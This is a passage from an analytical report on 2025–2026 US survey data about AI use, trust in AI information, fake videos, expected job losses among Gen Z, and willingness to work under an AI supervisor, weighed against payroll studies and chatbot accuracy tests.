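| Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945) | 18% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 54% |
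| Household income below $50,000 | 42% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 38% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 54% | 30% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 53% | 32% | 34% | 30% | 17% | 21% |
| Above $200,000 | 72% | 57% | 52% | 38% | 37% | 7% |

The main drop in AI use by age comes between Gen X and the baby boomers. Gen X were about as likely as millennials to have used AI for research, writing or medical advice. Use for personal advice was more common among younger people, falling from 24% in Gen Z to 12% in Gen X and 6% among baby boomers.

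Use of AI for writing and data analysis varied more with income than use for research did. Office work may partly explain this, since 49% of people in the richest households had used AI for school or work projects, compared with 19% in the poorest. People in the richest households were also the most likely to report using AI for companionship (12%, compared with 5% in the poorest), but their group is small enough that this gap could be due to chance.

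The share of people using AI for research rose in every generation and income bracket, but the share expecting AI to do more harm than good did not rise least where research use grew most. In the richest households, research use rose 21 points, the largest increase of any bracket, and expected harm rose 11 points. In the poorest households, research use rose 14 points and expected harm rose 1 point. In households earning $100,000 to $200,000, research use rose 10 points and expected harm rose 18. Four brackets are too few to settle whether using AI makes people more hopeful about it, but they don't support that idea, which the 2025 link between frequent use and favorable views had encouraged.

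### Why 33% and 27% do not measure the same thing

The Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 27% of adults had never used AI tools, down from 33% in an earlier survey. The 6-point fall is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, but the two surveys did not measure the same thing.

In 2025, "never" was one of four answers that interviewers offered when they asked how often people used AI tools. The third of adults who chose it did not hear the list of activities, and Quinnipiac recorded them as never using AI. In 2026, Quinnipiac dropped the frequency question and read the list to everybody. The 27% are the people who said, without any prompt, that they had never used AI tools. (The trend table labels both figures as volunteered, which is correct only for 2026.)

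The change in method could have raised or lowered the figure. People generally give an answer less often when they have to think of it themselves, so the 2026 method probably missed some non-users. But a person who had tried ChatGPT once could answer "rarely" in 2025. About a quarter of those who said "rarely" named no activity, and in 2026 people like them might well have said they had never used AI.

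The skipped list also affects the comparison of activities. Someone who said "never" in 2025 didn't hear the word "researching", which might have reminded them of an AI search summary. This cannot easily explain the whole 14-point rise in research. The "never" group shrank by 6 points, and even if all 6 had gone into research, 8 points of the rise would remain.

A somewhat better comparison is the share of adults who named any activity, which leaves out both the people recorded as never using AI and those who gave no answer. That share rose from 56% to 69%, though part of the rise may come from the 2026 list having eight activities instead of six. Chatbot use also grew, from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in June 2026, according to Pew figures quoted by States United. AI use clearly grew, but Quinnipiac's tables don't show how much the number of non-users fell.

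### Trust stayed where it was

Quinnipiac asked how often people thought they could trust "the information generated by AI". In March 2026, 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The first two answers total 21%, compared with 22% in 2025, and the last two total 76%, compared with 75%.

The 21% trust figure would have to change by more than about 4 points to stand out from chance. The Decoder's headline, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, is therefore wrong about trust, and the article itself describes the figures as virtually unchanged.

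Question order might have hidden a small rise in trust. In 2025 interviewers asked about trust right after asking how much people knew about AI. In 2026 they had also just asked how concerned people were about AI and whether it was moving faster than expected, which could have made some respondents more wary.

Younger people trusted AI more, with 26% of Gen Z and 15% of baby boomers trusting its information most or almost all of the time. Trust changed most among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, falling from 39% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. That 14-point drop is slightly more than the 12 points or so that chance could plausibly produce in groups of about 190. With 20 groups in the table, one such result would not be surprising by chance, but it is consistent with the same group's sharp turn toward expecting harm.

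The figures are too coarse to rule out that using AI makes people trust it. In 2025, 23% of people who used AI sometimes trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of people who never used it, a gap of only 12 points. If one adult in ten had gone from never using AI to using it sometimes, and had come to trust it as much as other occasional users, the national figure would have risen by 1.2 points, which is too little for a survey of this size to detect.

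NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also cannot show whether trust changed. It is based on surveys of AI use in April, August and November 2025, but only the November survey measured trust in the information AI provides.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot built to inform voters before the 2024 general election. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before seeing the data, and it involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and they reported stronger intentions to vote. People can therefore trust what a chatbot tells them, but this one was nonpartisan and tied to identified sources, and trusting such a tool is different from trusting AI information in general.

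### Whether use and distrust contradict each other

Half of adults used AI for research, but only a fifth trusted its information most of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction "striking".

At least 26% of adults, about half of those who had researched topics with AI, trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. Even if everyone who trusted AI and everyone who gave no answer on trust had used it for research, they would account for only 25% of adults, out of the 51% who had done so.

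People often use sources they don't fully trust. A student who asks a chatbot for five books on a subject and looks them up in a library catalog needs very little trust in the chatbot, because the catalog won't list a book that doesn't exist. People who ask for a picture or a draft email can judge the result by looking at it. Trust matters most when an answer is hard to check and a mistake would do serious harm, as with medical advice, which 20% of adults had sought from AI.

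The two questions also cover different things. People choose which tasks to use AI for, and presumably pick ones where it works for them. The trust question covers AI-generated information in general, including fake videos and machine-written websites as well as chatbot replies. Someone could trust ChatGPT with recipes and still say they can trust AI information only some of the time.

Trust in some federal information is also low. In September 2026, AP-NORC (2026) reported that only 18% of adults had at least quite a bit of trust in federal information on inflation and living costs, and 16% in federal information on health care. The answer scales differ, so we cannot use these figures to rank AI against the government, but they suggest that 21% is not exceptionally low for a source that many people use.

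It is more doubtful that people check what AI gives them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of the others may check elsewhere, or ask only about things that don't matter much. But one voter who used AI to research candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they felt "a bit lazy" and were "not sure that everything was correct". Relying on answers one doubts is risky, though not contradictory. Quinnipiac did not ask about checking, so the number of people who do this is unknown.

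### How often chatbots are wrong

Whether the distrust is deserved depends on how often AI is wrong, and measured error rates vary widely by subject and by what counts as an error.

Voting rules are a good test of chatbots' accuracy because official answers exist. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions from ten states to the free default models of six companies, with web search on. They compared each response with a full answer they had written from official sources. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were plainly inaccurate. The error rate is 12% if only false or outdated responses count, and 29% if incomplete or unclear ones count too. Omissions can matter as much as mistakes, because a voter who isn't told about a required step may have their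 ballot rejected.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Only 55% of all responses in Spanish were accurate and complete. The results were probably worse than average because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for having rules that had recently changed or were in dispute, and queried most models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps.

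States United got better results with simpler questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers contained a factual error. In early 2026, none of 402 responses did. That is progress, though at least 79 of the 402 were only lists of links, with no text that could be wrong. ChatGPT also left declared candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

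Chatbots did worse when asked for a complete voter guide. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the country. Of these, 48% did not name the congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides placed the voter in the wrong district. Some of the errors came from voter websites that were apparently AI-generated.

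The best-known figures for news are older. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists review about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) presented the study as an international extension of earlier BBC research. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common, at 31%. Invented details and outdated information affected 20%, so citing the 45% as the share of false answers more than doubles the accuracy problem.

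More recent tests found many errors in AI answers about the news. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of responses contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a rate of nearly 36% for election questions. AI judges scored the responses and agreed with human experts 86% of the time, so some of the reported errors may be scoring mistakes. A single wrong date also counts as much as a wrong conclusion in these rates.

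Chatbots did better at rejecting falsehoods. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found in an August test that chatbots mostly debunked the propaganda and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A year earlier, NewsGuard found that chatbots gave wrong answers to 35% of its prompts about provably false claims. The tests used different claims, so they do not establish a trend.

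Taken literally, "hardly ever" is too harsh for current chatbots. Even the weakest model in the English voting test gave correct and complete answers three times in five, and the best would merit "most of the time". But average accuracy is of limited use to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable, but that some chatbots presented outdated facts as current and a few changed their answers from one day to the next.

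Links to sources only partly solve the problem. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's AI summaries often cited sources that did not support them, with error rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model. I think the most common answer in Quinnipiac's poll, "only some of the time", is sensible for news and voting questions. None of these tests covers the mix of recipes, homework and travel plans people bring to chatbots, where the error rate may be much lower.

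### Spotting and sharing fake videos

Most adults (56%) were confident they could tell an authentic video or recording from an AI-generated fake, including 18% who were very confident. Yet 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated.

| Generation | Confident they can spot a fake | Have shared an AI-generated video unknowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 76% | 38% |
| Millennials | 70% | 35% |
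| Gen X | 55% | 25% |
| Baby boomers | 35% | 18% |
| Silent Generation | 21% | 12% |

The most confident generations were also the most likely to have been fooled. Younger people probably watch and share far more videos, which gives them more chances both to learn what fakes look like and to pass one on, so the pattern doesn't necessarily show overconfidence. It may also take some skill to notice afterward that a video was fake. Men were more confident than women (60% against 52%), but about as likely to have shared a fake (28% against 27%).

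If respondents remembered correctly, more than 28% of adults must have passed on an AI-generated video, because anyone who never found out would have answered no. Adults who don't share videos also answered no. If only half of adults share videos, more than half of those who do have discovered that they made this mistake. The question did not distinguish between a fabricated speech by a politician and a harmless animal clip.

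Quinnipiac measured people's confidence but did not test them with videos. Researchers could check whether the 56% are right about themselves by showing people equal numbers of real and generated clips and comparing each person's score with the 50% expected from guessing. The result would quickly become outdated as video generators improved.

People cannot depend on chatbots to spot false content for them. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and more than one responded with misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction.

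## March 2026: fears of job losses and the pessimism of Gen Z

In March 2026, 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both figures had risen since April 2025. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll give these results:

| Answer | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change from 2025, in points | Margin of error for the change |
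|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults:** AI likely to decrease job opportunities | no figure | 56% | 70% | +14 | ±4.3 |
| Likely to increase them | no figure | 13% | 7% | −6 | ±2.7 |
| Not much difference | no figure | 24% | 18% | −6 | ±3.7 |
| **Employed adults:** concerned that AI may make own job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% | +9 | ±5.3 |
| of whom very concerned | 8% | 6% | 10% | +4 | ±3.3 |
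| Not concerned at all | 55% | 56% | 48% | −8 | ±6.1 |

The margins of error again assume a design effect of 1.6. Employed people made up 63% of adults in March 2026; the 67% in the trend tables is a misprint.

Neither rise is likely to be due to chance. The expectation of fewer jobs rose by more percentage points, but concern about one's own job grew proportionally more, by about two fifths compared with a quarter.

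Employed respondents' concern about their own jobs fell 3 points between May 2023 and April 2025, a change that could easily be due to chance. The March 2026 figure is 6 points above the 2023 figure, which is only just outside the margin of error, assuming the 2023 survey had about as many employed respondents as the later ones.

Question order is less of a problem here than for the harm-or-good question. In both years, interviewers asked respondents about job opportunities, then whether they had a job, then how concerned they were about losing it to AI.

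### How both answers can be right

Tamilla Triantoro, the business professor who called this pattern the "Workforce Paradox" in 2025, said in 2026 that people seemed "more willing to predict a tougher market" than to imagine losing out themselves. That may be true of some people, but the two answers do not contradict each other.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers. Over the next few years 200 of them retire or move away, and normally 200 newcomers, most of them young, would replace them. But AI allows employers to manage with 900 people, so they lay off 20 workers and leave 80 of the 200 vacancies unfilled.

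One job in ten has disappeared, so everyone who expected fewer job opportunities was right. But only 20 of the 1,000 workers (2%) lost their jobs to AI, so nearly everyone who had not worried about their own job was also right. The newcomers bear most of the loss. They find 120 openings instead of 200, a drop of 40%, and compete for them with the 20 laid-off workers. Even if employers had made all 100 cuts through layoffs, 90% of the workers would have kept their jobs.

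The wording also widens the gap. The question about job opportunities covers any decrease, however small, and sets no time limit. People would express concern about their own job only if they thought it could become obsolete while they still needed it. A 63-year-old translator could reasonably expect AI to shrink the profession without being concerned about their own job.

Some workers may still underestimate their own risk. A pollster could test this by asking workers how likely they are to lose their job, and how likely others in the same occupation are to lose theirs. If workers on average rate their own risk as lower than that of others in their occupation, some of them must be wrong.

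Party differences suggest that people judge the labor market and their own jobs on different grounds. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected fewer job opportunities, but employed Democrats were no more concerned about their own jobs than employed Republicans (24% against 26%). Politics and the news probably influence views of the whole labor market somewhat, while people can judge their own job by what they see at work.

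Only 4% of the 1,191 registered voters in the same survey named the loss of a job, whatever the cause, as their biggest personal financial concern, compared with 21% for healthcare costs and 13% for food (Quinnipiac University, *More Voters Think War with Iran Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). Retired voters have no job to lose, but even if everyone who named job loss was employed, they would make up only about 6% of employed voters, assuming that voters were as likely to work as other adults. Voters could choose only one concern from a list of 11, so someone worried about both AI and medical bills may have named the bills.

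### Gen Z and the labor market

Gen Z were the most pessimistic generation about jobs:

| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities, April 2025 | March 2026 | Rise in points | Expect more job opportunities, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 61% | 81% | 20 | 4% |
| Millennials | 61% | 71% | 10 | 6% |
| Gen X | 56% | 67% | 11 | 7% |
| Baby boomers | 56% | 66% | 10 | 10% |
| Silent Generation | 33% | 57% | 24 | 13% |

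In 2025, Gen Z and millennials were equally likely to expect fewer jobs. With about 200 Gen Z respondents in each survey, chance could explain a change of about 11 points, but not the 20-point rise. It is less certain that Gen Z's pessimism rose more than millennials', because the difference between the two rises is within its margin of error of about 14 points. But in March 2026 Gen Z were about 13 points more pessimistic than all older adults together, which is well outside the margin of error for that comparison. The Silent Generation's rise was even larger, but it is probably based on very few interviews.

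This pessimism was specific to work. Gen Z were no more likely than other adults to expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

Gallup also found young adults more negative about AI than older adults. Its research with Bentley University reported that perceptions of AI had worsened, particularly among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Nearly half of people aged 18 to 29, almost the same group as Quinnipiac's Gen Z, thought AI did more harm than good, according to Semafor, compared with 39% of all adults. Gallup's question was not limited to day-to-day life. Young adults may therefore be more pessimistic than others about AI's effects on society and the economy, but not about its effects on them personally. However, two polls with different wordings are weak evidence for this.

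### Are the people who know AI best the most pessimistic?

Triantoro linked Gen Z's pessimism to their familiarity with AI, saying that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions." Quinnipiac asked how much people felt they knew about AI and whether workers used it in their jobs, but it did not measure fluency.

| Generation | Say they know a great deal or a good amount about AI | Employed: use AI at work | Employed: concerned about own job, April 2025 | March 2026 |
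|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 64% | 21% | 19% | 26% |
| Millennials | 52% | 37% | 24% | 34% |
| Gen X | 47% | 39% | 23% | 25% |
| Baby boomers | 29% | 28% | 18% | 35% |

Generations that claimed more knowledge of AI were also more likely to expect it to reduce jobs, which supports the remark. But only the pessimism was "moving" between 2025 and 2026. The share of Gen Z claiming to know at least a good amount about AI was 67% in 2025 and 64% in 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

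In comparisons by sex and income, however, the groups that claimed more knowledge of AI were less likely to expect fewer jobs. Men were more likely than women to say they knew at least a good amount about AI (49% against 41%), but less likely to expect fewer jobs (65% against 74%). In households with incomes above $200,000, 61% claimed this much knowledge and 63% expected fewer jobs. In households below $50,000, the figures were 42% and 72%. So knowing about AI does not generally go with pessimism about jobs, and Gen Z's pessimism probably has more to do with their age. Quinnipiac did not publish job expectations by level of knowledge, which would have been a more direct test.

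Gen Z's familiarity with AI also comes mostly from outside their jobs. Among employed people, 21% of Gen Z used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennials. If the survey reached about 120 employed people from Gen Z and 220 employed millennials, that 16-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 12 points. Yet 42% of all Gen Z adults had used AI for school or work projects, the highest share of any generation. Many Gen Z adults are presumably students, or work in shops and restaurants where they have little use for a chatbot.

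Gen Z workers were less concerned about their own jobs than millennial workers (26% against 34%), though this difference could be chance. Concern rose most among working baby boomers, from 18% to 35%. That rise exceeds the roughly 13 points that chance could produce in a group of about 130, but it warrants some caution because comparing four generations makes it more likely that one will show a large change by chance.

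Gen Z are like the newcomers in the town with 1,000 jobs. For example, a 20-year-old who waits tables while studying accounting may not expect AI to take over the restaurant job, but may well fear that accounting firms will stop hiring beginners. They would tell Quinnipiac that AI will reduce job opportunities but does not threaten their own job.

Quinnipiac's polls don't show whether use of AI at work grew between 2025 and 2026, because the answer choices changed. In March 2026, workers could answer yes or no, and 32% said they were using AI to help them do their job. In 2025, they had four choices, and 7% said very often, 20% sometimes, 25% rarely and 47% never. Use rose from 27% to 32% if people who use AI rarely would answer no to the 2026 question, but fell from 52% to 32% if they would answer yes.

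### White-collar, blue-collar and other workers

White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities (71% and 73%). But 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own job, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. This 10-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. The difference is clearer in the share who had no concern at all, which was 41% of white-collar workers and 60% of blue-collar workers.

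White-collar workers were also far more likely to use AI at work (49% compared with 18%). They may have seen how much of their work it can do. But workers in the richest households used AI the most (62%) and were the least concerned about their own jobs (21%). In the poorest households, only 11% of workers used AI at work, but 30% were concerned. Well-paid workers may expect to direct AI rather than compete with it, or have savings to fall back on.

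Concern probably rose most among the quarter of workers who described their job as "something else," whose answers Quinnipiac did not publish separately. Subtracting the other two groups from the total suggests that about 17% of these workers were concerned in 2025 and about 37% in 2026. Rounding makes both estimates uncertain by a few points, but the rise is still much larger than the 11 points that chance could produce in a group of about 200.

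The tables do not show what jobs these people had. Employed women were more likely than men to call their job "something else" (32% against 18%). They were also more concerned about AI making their job obsolete (39% against 23%).

### Payroll evidence on young workers

The best-known evidence that AI may already be reducing employment among young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that processes payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The Stanford researchers published their first results in August 2025, between Quinnipiac's two surveys, and extended them a year later with data up to June 2026.

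The researchers followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have stood at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore

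1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and among people aged 35 to 49 employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they got rid of young workers in those jobs at a higher rate. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. If the same is true outside ADP's clients, it makes sense for young people to worry more about finding a job than about keeping one.

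Two further results suggest that AI is a cause. Using data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its chatbot Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed whole tasks to Claude. Occupations where users mainly worked with Claude's help did not show the same decline. In the states with the highest use of Claude, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use.

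The researchers also found that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. This may be one reason employed women expressed more concern about their jobs than employed men in the Quinnipiac poll.

### Other explanations for the gap

Critics objected to the first version immediately, according to Fortune (2026). Some of their explanations account for little of the gap. Technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations. Interest rates rose in 2022, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the result almost unchanged.

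Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. At firms the researchers could follow from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the larger set of firms starting in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

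How much this weakens the case depends on why graduates' occupations did badly. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made them less attractive to employers, the adjustment corrects an error. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment also removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

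Exposed occupations had also diverged from the least exposed before ChatGPT, gaining about 13 points on them during the pandemic. That gain was complete by late 2022, and they then lost about 30 points. Reversing the pandemic gain accounts for only about 13 points of that fall and does not explain the other 17.

Remote work is another possible explanation, besides AI, for the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study reported by CBS News. The study's economists argue that companies avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train remotely. They attribute 64% of the rise to remote work, according to The Daily Upside, and note that youth unemployment started to rise before generative AI spread.

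That is about 0.4 of the 0.6 points, and it concerns unemployment among all young graduates, not employment in exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, the relative fall shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

*Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, blames a general shortage of hiring. Employers in all industries are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. The information sector, which many consider especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. In a companion analysis, EPI found that employment had grown in the occupations young graduates tend to fill.

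A general hiring slump could explain why young workers do worse than older ones, but it would not by itself explain why they do worse in occupations exposed to AI. It might explain this indirectly, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they hire more of their workers at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in occupations with few graduates and among workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both. EPI's point about the information sector is weaker, since accountants and customer service workers in other industries can be just as exposed.

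### Why national surveys show much less

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which include few very small firms and relatively many people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures for 2022 to 2024 with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but only 2 points in the census survey, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

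The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some, but not most, of the discrepancy. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

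The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found little change in the labor market as a whole. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a Brookings article by researchers behind the study, describes how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI should have fallen. It stayed almost constant, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

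This is compatible with the payroll results. In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 were less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them had been in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers would remove at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6% of all jobs. A study of the whole labor market could easily miss a change that small. The Budget Lab's researchers accept this, writing that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but not a burning house. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for their part, also found no widespread job losses. Total employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The Budget Lab results described by Brookings end in the summer of 2025, however, so they say nothing about the following year.

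### Recent graduates

The job market for recent graduates was weak but had not collapsed. According to the New York Fed, the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 5.7% in the fourth. The share who were underemployed, meaning they worked in a job that does not usually require a degree, reached 42.5%, the highest since 2020.

In the first quarter of 2026, unemployment among recent graduates was still 5.7% and underemployment had eased to 41.5%, according to Quartz (2026). Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* put their unemployment at 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for the whole workforce, although graduates normally have the lower rate. These figures cover every occupation, so they cannot show how much of the weakness is due to AI, and they exclude the many members of Gen Z without a degree.

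Gen Z had some reason to be more pessimistic than older people, but their views changed much more abruptly than the job market did. The shortfall in the payroll data grew by 4 points in the eleven months after July 2025, while the share of Gen Z expecting fewer job opportunities rose 20 points between the two surveys.

Quinnipiac's respondents were making a prediction, however, so a stable job market up to mid-2026 does not prove the 70% wrong. The Budget Lab's researchers warn that the larger risk may come from companies redesigning whole processes around AI, rather than from employees using chatbots. In the Anthropic data they cite, people getting help with their work made up about half of the use of Claude as a chatbot. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of tasks were automation.

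## March 2026: willingness to work under an AI supervisor

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults whether they would be willing to take "a job where your direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their hours. Fifteen percent were willing and 80% were unwilling. Only 5% had no opinion, compared with 11% on the harm-or-good question. Quinnipiac had not asked this in 2025, so the poll doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

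| Group | Willing | Unwilling | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Gen Z | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| Millennials | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| Gen X | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| Baby boomers | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Silent Generation | 7% | 78% | 15% |
| Household income below $50,000 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| Above $200,000 | 13% | 85% | 1% |
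| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| Republicans | 16% | 78% | 6% |
| Democrats | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Independents | 14% | 84% | 3% |

The clearest difference is between the poorest households and everyone else. If about 300 respondents were in the lowest income bracket and 800 in the other three, the 8-point gap in willingness is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. The poorest respondents were also less likely to say they were unwilling.

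One possible explanation is that the poorest households are less able to turn down a job, whoever the supervisor is. Some may also have had worse human supervisors. A greater liking for AI is unlikely to be the reason, because these households were the most likely to expect AI to do more harm than good and, in 2025, were the least comfortable with AI screening job applications.

The age difference is weaker than the income difference. Gen Z and millennials were about 6 or 7 points more likely than older adults to say they were willing, just outside a margin of error of about 5 points, but they were hardly less likely to say they were unwilling. Gen Z were more likely than baby boomers to give either answer, because almost all of them answered the question. The 7% figure for the Silent Generation comes from very few interviews, and many people of that age presumably no longer think about taking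 a job. Many young adults also earn little, so the age and income differences may partly reflect each other.

The other differences are too small to rely on. The 5-point gap between blue-collar and white-collar workers has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 4-point gap between Republicans and Democrats has a margin of about 6. People without a four-year degree were 4 points more willing than graduates, which could also be due to chance.

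Men and women were about equally willing to have an AI supervisor (15% and 14%), although men were much more hopeful about AI in their daily lives. While 34% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, only 20% were willing to have an AI supervisor or had no opinion. So at least 14% of adults, or about two fifths of the optimists, expected more good than harm but were unwilling to have an AI supervisor.

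### What the question leaves out

The question describes what the AI supervisor would do but leaves out what the job would pay, whether workers could appeal to a person, who would be answerable for the program's mistakes, and whether it could discipline or dismiss people. Respondents may therefore have pictured anything from an app that hands out shifts to a program that reads every email and fires people.

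Quinnipiac also did not specify what the AI supervisor would replace. Someone with a fair and helpful boss would give up more than someone whose boss plays favorites. It did not ask whether people would be willing to work for a human supervisor they had never met, so we don't know how many of the 80% were refusing AI in particular and how many were wary of any unknown boss.

The preceding questions may have made respondents slightly less willing to work under an AI supervisor. Interviewers had just asked about fake videos, AI-generated political ads and whether respondents had ever shared an AI-generated video by mistake.

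People give up nothing by refusing a hypothetical job. In practice they weigh the whole job, and someone who would refuse an AI supervisor at $20 an hour might accept one at $24, or at $20 if the alternative was unemployment. Employers can also introduce such a system gradually. A worker whose company automates first the shift schedule, then the task list, then the performance scores may never face a clear point at which to refuse. Many people already use AI for research without much trust in its answers, so doubts about AI do not necessarily stop people from using it.

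Still, the 80% majority is so large that a few changes to the wording would probably not turn it into a minority, and at least 75% were unwilling in every group that Quinnipiac published. Quinnipiac could measure how much the terms matter by asking a random half of the sample the original question and the other half a version in which a human manager reviews any decision to discipline or dismiss the respondent.

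### How much managing software already does

Software already commonly assigns tasks and sets schedules. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software does all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning, scheduling, monitoring or rating what workers do. The best international figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, summarizes the survey in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The survey covered 15 uses of software, including allocating work schedules and activities.

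| Managers whose firms use software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do at least one of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

A firm counts as a user in these figures if it has one tool that meets the definition, even if the tool affects only a single department, so the figures do not mean that 90% of American workers have an AI boss. The definition also covers software without any AI, and even tools that only collect data on workers. A human manager may also remain in charge and be free to overrule the software, so a program that drafts next week's shifts is very different from the "direct supervisor" in Quinnipiac's question.

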